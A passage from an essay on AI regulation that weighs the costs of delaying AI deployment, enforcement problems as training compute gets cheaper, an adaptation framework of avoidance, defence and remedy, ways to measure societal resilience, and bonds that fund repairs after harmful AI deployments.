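It would be easier to base stricter rules on facts that a regulator can check in advance, such as whether a developer will publish its model's parameters, whether an agent can create accounts on outside services, and whether a city has a working alternative to its software. These facts show how difficult it would be to repair harm, but not that harm will occur. Rules based on these facts alone would cover many harmless systems, so a regulator would also need some evidence of danger.

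### What caution costs

Delaying the release of an AI system also causes irreversible losses. Inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial found more polyps while they had AI, and a later release does not help a patient whose cancer goes unnoticed during the delay. The OECD similarly notes that acting early on climate policy may waste money that cannot be recovered, but waiting allows irreversible warming.

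Gans argues that the evidence for AI's benefits is stronger than the evidence for many of its feared harms, and that even the prospect of regulation can discourage adoption. He cites research finding that patents for medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of liability. Acemoglu and Lensman reply in effect that a short delay sacrifices little if a technology will bring growing benefits for a very long time. This follows in their model, which adds up the benefits to a representative household, but it is less persuasive for people so old or ill that they would miss the benefits entirely.

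Acemoglu and Lensman recommend delays that vary by sector. If regulators can tax each sector separately, they can in principle set the right pace for each. Otherwise, banning the technology only in the sectors with the greatest potential for harm may still help. For example, a government could delay the use of AI in child custody decisions while letting people use the same model to plan holidays.

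Caution can be especially expensive for small developers. A start-up may run out of money during a year of trials without revenue that a large company could pay for. Rules that favour models that can be withdrawn also favour hosted models over open ones, even when a new open model can do nothing that existing ones can't.

Enforcement gets harder too as development becomes cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues report that the computing used to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. If regulators kept a fixed capability threshold, they would eventually have to supervise very small firms and perhaps individuals, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable. A threshold that moves with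 the most advanced models would cover fewer developers but would let older capabilities spread without control.

### Adaptation

For capabilities that will spread anyway, Bernardi and colleagues ask how society can reduce the damage. They describe a chain of five stages: someone develops a system, it becomes available, someone uses it in a potentially harmful way, an initial harm occurs, and this leads to wider damage. Controls on AI systems act on development and availability. Adaptation acts on the later stages:

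- *Avoidance* makes harmful use less likely, for example by making it difficult or punishing it.
- *Defence* reduces the chance that harmful use succeeds.
- *Remedy* limits the damage after an initial harm.

In one example, criminals use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up passwords. The company can avoid some attacks by keeping its staff's contact details private. It can defend itself by training staff and letting very few people open sensitive files. It can limit the damage from a theft by placing false documents among the real ones beforehand.

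The framework also fits the false references, although Bernardi and colleagues don't discuss them. Journals could discourage careless use of chatbots by requiring authors to supply a working link for each reference that has one. Editors could check the references automatically before publication, publishers could correct papers already in print, and search engines could remove entries for works that don't exist. None of these steps would require anyone to identify the chatbot responsible. In the stock model, the checks reduce a, the corrections raise d, and removing false entries reduces g.

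To keep adapting as AI changes, people have to repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues call a society's capacity to do this *resilience*. They note that society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and that AI may change faster than institutions can respond. They therefore also recommend staged release, which gives people time to prepare.

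Later work has tried to measure resilience. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators of how well a society could cope with advanced AI. It describes a tension between preserving existing institutions and changing them. For example, a university could respond to chatbots by returning to handwritten exams, which preserves its old way of assessing students, or by assessing how students work with AI, which changes it. An indicator that measured only a return to normal would miss the second response.

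There is little evidence that adaptation works for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested". It lists measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, planning responses to cyberattacks and teaching media literacy. Research on disasters, health and climate suggests that such preparation can help, but these measures have very different aims, so success with one is weak evidence that the others will work.

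*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) also points out that organisations tend to invest too little in resilience because its benefits are spread over many people. A journal that cleans up its references protects every researcher who might have copied them, but it bears the cost alone. The paper proposes assessing what companies that deploy AI agents contribute to resilience, which could help governments decide which companies to reward or press to do more.

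### Money set aside for repair

Some industries must provide money for repair before the damage occurs. In the United States, a coal company must post a bond before it receives a surface mining permit. The bond must be large enough for the authorities to restore the land if the company does not. American nuclear operators must provide funds to dismantle their reactors. In the EU, the prices that landfill operators charge must cover the estimated cost of closing the site and caring for it for at least 30 years.

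The AI Act doesn't require providers to offer a financial guarantee for repairs. If the imaginary city in Frimpong's protocol had demanded one from its supplier, it could have estimated the basic cost of repair in advance. Reviewing 1,500 stopped benefits at €500 each would cost €750,000, and correcting 6,000 files at €50 each would cost €300,000. The supplier would deposit the total of €1.05 million, or have a bank guarantee it, and get the money back once an auditor confirmed the repairs were complete. Unlike a product liability claim, the guarantee would pay for repairs even if the supplier had gone bankrupt.

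Setting a financial guarantee that included compensation would be much harder. The Dutch redress operation has cost far more per parent than repairing a file would. Mining authorities can use earlier sites to estimate the cost of restoring land, but few organisations have published the full cost of withdrawing an AI system. A guarantee also does little for diffuse effects, because nobody knows whom to pay or what to repair, and money cannot restore what is irreversibly lost.

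A guarantee of €1 million could keep a small supplier out of the market. The city could scale the amount to the number of people affected, or let suppliers buy insurance. Neither solution works well for someone who publishes an open-weight model for free, since that person can't know who will use it or for what. It makes more sense to require the guarantee from the organisation that uses a model for high-stakes purposes, because it knows whose records the system will change and can stop using the system.
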